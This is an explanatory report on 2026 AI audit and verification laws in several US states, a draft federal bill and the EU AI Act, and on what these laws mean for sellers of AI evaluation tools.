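Virginia and Connecticut passed laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs) months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, nevertheless calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

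Virginia was first, in April 2026, as announced by Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes IVOs. But the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only orders that legislative commission to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and report by 1 November 2026. The commission doesn't appear to have published its report yet.

Connecticut followed in May with the first actual programme. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), it runs for three years from July 2027, although Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes a four-year pilot. The state will approve up to five IVOs, and companies can choose whether to take part.

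Connecticut's programme gives commercial evaluators unusual influence. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure that level. A company that sells agent tests might propose that an agent may make a wrong payment in no more than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. If the state agreed, the company would then test agents against a standard it had mostly written itself. The state does set minimum requirements in its agreement with each IVO. It can also withdraw approval if a serious flaw in the IVO's methods results in a verified model causing the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent.

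A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party, not the state, sues it for injury or property damage, and only if the lawsuit concerns a risk the verification covered. The company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction.

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers, doesn't require audits. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) and the New York State Assembly's matching bill, *A. 11636* (2026), would add them. Each year, an outside verifier would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. From 2029, the verifier would need state accreditation.

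The bills are stricter than the Illinois law. The state could read the full report, and the verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. The verifier would also check whether the developer had redacted more than the law allows and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the findings. The Assembly bill went to a committee in July. If the legislature doesn't pass the bills by the end of 2026, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

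### What Congress might do

A federal law could replace some of these state rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

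NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the IVOs. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, they would examine the models with their own tools instead of only checking whether a developer had kept its promises. In the earlier example, an IVO could run its own test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, which the Illinois law doesn't require. An IVO that found a violation or an imminent threat would tell the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

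Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in exchange for these audits, states would lose the power to enforce some of their own AI laws for three years, probably including the law in Illinois. The Illinois law already lets developers comply through federal audits instead, if those are at least about as strict.

The draft's prospects are uncertain after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Its sponsors had released it for comment before formally introducing a bill, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) explains, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of competing AI bills by September. Any bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse.

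Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects AI laws to keep differing between states, but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. A Democratic House will probably want stronger safety rules before it agrees to suspend state laws. Even then, a federal law might do little for companies that sell tests to ordinary businesses. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the June draft does not directly cover most deployers, the companies that use AI models in their own products.

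### What the companies want

OpenAI and Anthropic both support outside checks on frontier developers, but they disagree about how much power the auditors and the government should have.

OpenAI backed both California laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The plan OpenAI published in June is close to the SOC 2 model. As Fathom describes it, developers would hire their own auditors, and CAISI would decide how audits are conducted but not how safe a model has to be. The government could advise on a release but not block it.

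Anthropic wants to go further, arguing that "self-assessment is not enough." It proposes licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Its proposal would also let the government block a model if an outside assessment found the risk unacceptable. Fathom prefers this approach, which would create more work for licensed IVOs.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposed both California laws. It argued that California was creating its own system of audits and standards while national and international ones were still developing. The concern is reasonable, since a company that sells agents in several states doesn't want to pay for a different audit in each. But SB 813 directs the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements. The objection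 will be much stronger if the agency fails to do this.

### Europe requires more records than audits

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for logs, test records and assessments. They apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to make decisions about jobs, education and credit. An agent that decides which bank customers get loans would count as high-risk, but a refund agent normally would not.

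Suppose a start-up sells such a loan agent to a bank. Article 12 requires the agent to log events automatically while it is in use, so the logs record real decisions rather than tests. The start-up and the bank must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The start-up must also prepare technical documentation and keep it for ten years after it puts the agent on the market. Annex IV of the Act lists the required contents, including the testing methods, the measures of accuracy, and test logs and reports that the people responsible have signed and dated. This is the clearest legal requirement for the kind of records evaluation tools produce. A start-up that tested its agent in OpenAI's Evals and lost the results when the service closed could have trouble meeting it.

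The Act also requires a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. The law firm Cooley compares this with the Illinois audits because both require companies to back up their claims. But for lending, hiring and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the maker assesses its own system and signs a declaration. The maker needs an outside assessor for some biometric identification systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as certain medical devices.

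A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Vendors that hoped the Act would bring them customers in 2026 have to wait.

Different rules apply to companies that make general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Most of the leading ones have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have outside evaluators test those models for large-scale risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. These evaluators test the model itself, while auditors in Illinois will check whether the developer followed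 the rules.

### How New York City's audit law went unmet

New York City's experience suggests that many companies will not get an audit just because a law requires one. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of software they use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, and to publish a summary of the results.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the software. But publishing that ratio may give evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, so the employer has a good reason not to publish it.

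For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports, from less than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices of the kind employers must give applicants. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them. It applies only when software replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and each employer decides whether its software does. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

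In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

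Illinois should find it easier to enforce its law, because the law covers very few companies and the state must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered, so anyone can check whether each has published an audit. The maximum penalty for a first violation is also much higher, at $1 million compared with New York City's $500. A European law that covers thousands of loan and hiring systems will be harder to enforce, especially since each company first decides for itself whether its system is high-risk.

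### Who gains from these laws?

Most makers of evaluation software will gain little from audits of frontier developers. If eight developers each paid $3 million a year for an Illinois audit, the market would total $24 million a year, less than a quarter of Arena's annualized revenue in June 2026. The audits would suit accounting firms and specialist evaluators of advanced models better than vendors such as Braintrust, whose customers mostly build products on other companies' models.

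Vendors still use the laws to market to those customers. In *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), Airia, which sells AI management software, acknowledges that the law directly covers only a few large developers. It then warns companies that use AI against concluding that "this doesn't apply to you", although the audit requirement does not apply to them.

The law could still affect them indirectly. DLA Piper considers it an open question whether the published audits will influence companies that build on the audited models. For example, a bank might ask the refund start-up for the latest audit of OpenAI. But that audit wouldn't show whether the start-up's agent stays within its $100 limit, so the bank would still need evidence about the agent.

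A vendor's records can support many of these legal checks, even where the vendor isn't allowed to do the checking:

| Situation | How a vendor's records could help | Who must reach the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of a frontier developer in Illinois | Show that it ran the tests its framework promised | Independent third party |
| Covered AI audit in California from 2029 | Provide evidence that the auditor examines and keeps | Registered auditor |
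| Lawsuit over an agent in California | Show what the seller tested and what it knew | The court |
| High-risk loan or hiring system in the EU | Fill the technical file with signed test reports | The maker |
| AI in certain medical devices in the EU | Supply part of the same file | Outside assessor |
| Hiring software in New York City | Supply selection rates for each group | Independent auditor |

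OpenAI could use Promptfoo to produce evidence for its audit in Illinois, but Promptfoo could not be the auditor because OpenAI owns it. An independent vendor might qualify, but it would need auditing skills as well as good software. The Illinois law doesn't mention investors, so a vendor could apparently audit a developer even if the same investment firm owned shares in both.

Records can also hurt the company that keeps them. Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. If the refund start-up's traces show that it knew about the four-payment trick and released the agent anyway, a shop's lawyer will want them as evidence. Some companies may therefore prefer to test less or delete the results early. The EU's ten-year rule makes that harder for high-risk systems, but most refund agents fall outside it.

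Vendors that sell to ordinary businesses have the most to gain in Europe, where many companies will need test records but no outside auditor. A free tool from a model provider can also produce those records, as long as the company saves them properly. Certifiers have a better opportunity in California, because AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. If enough buyers and accounting firms adopted AIUC-1 before 2029, auditors might have to use it even though the law doesn't mention it.
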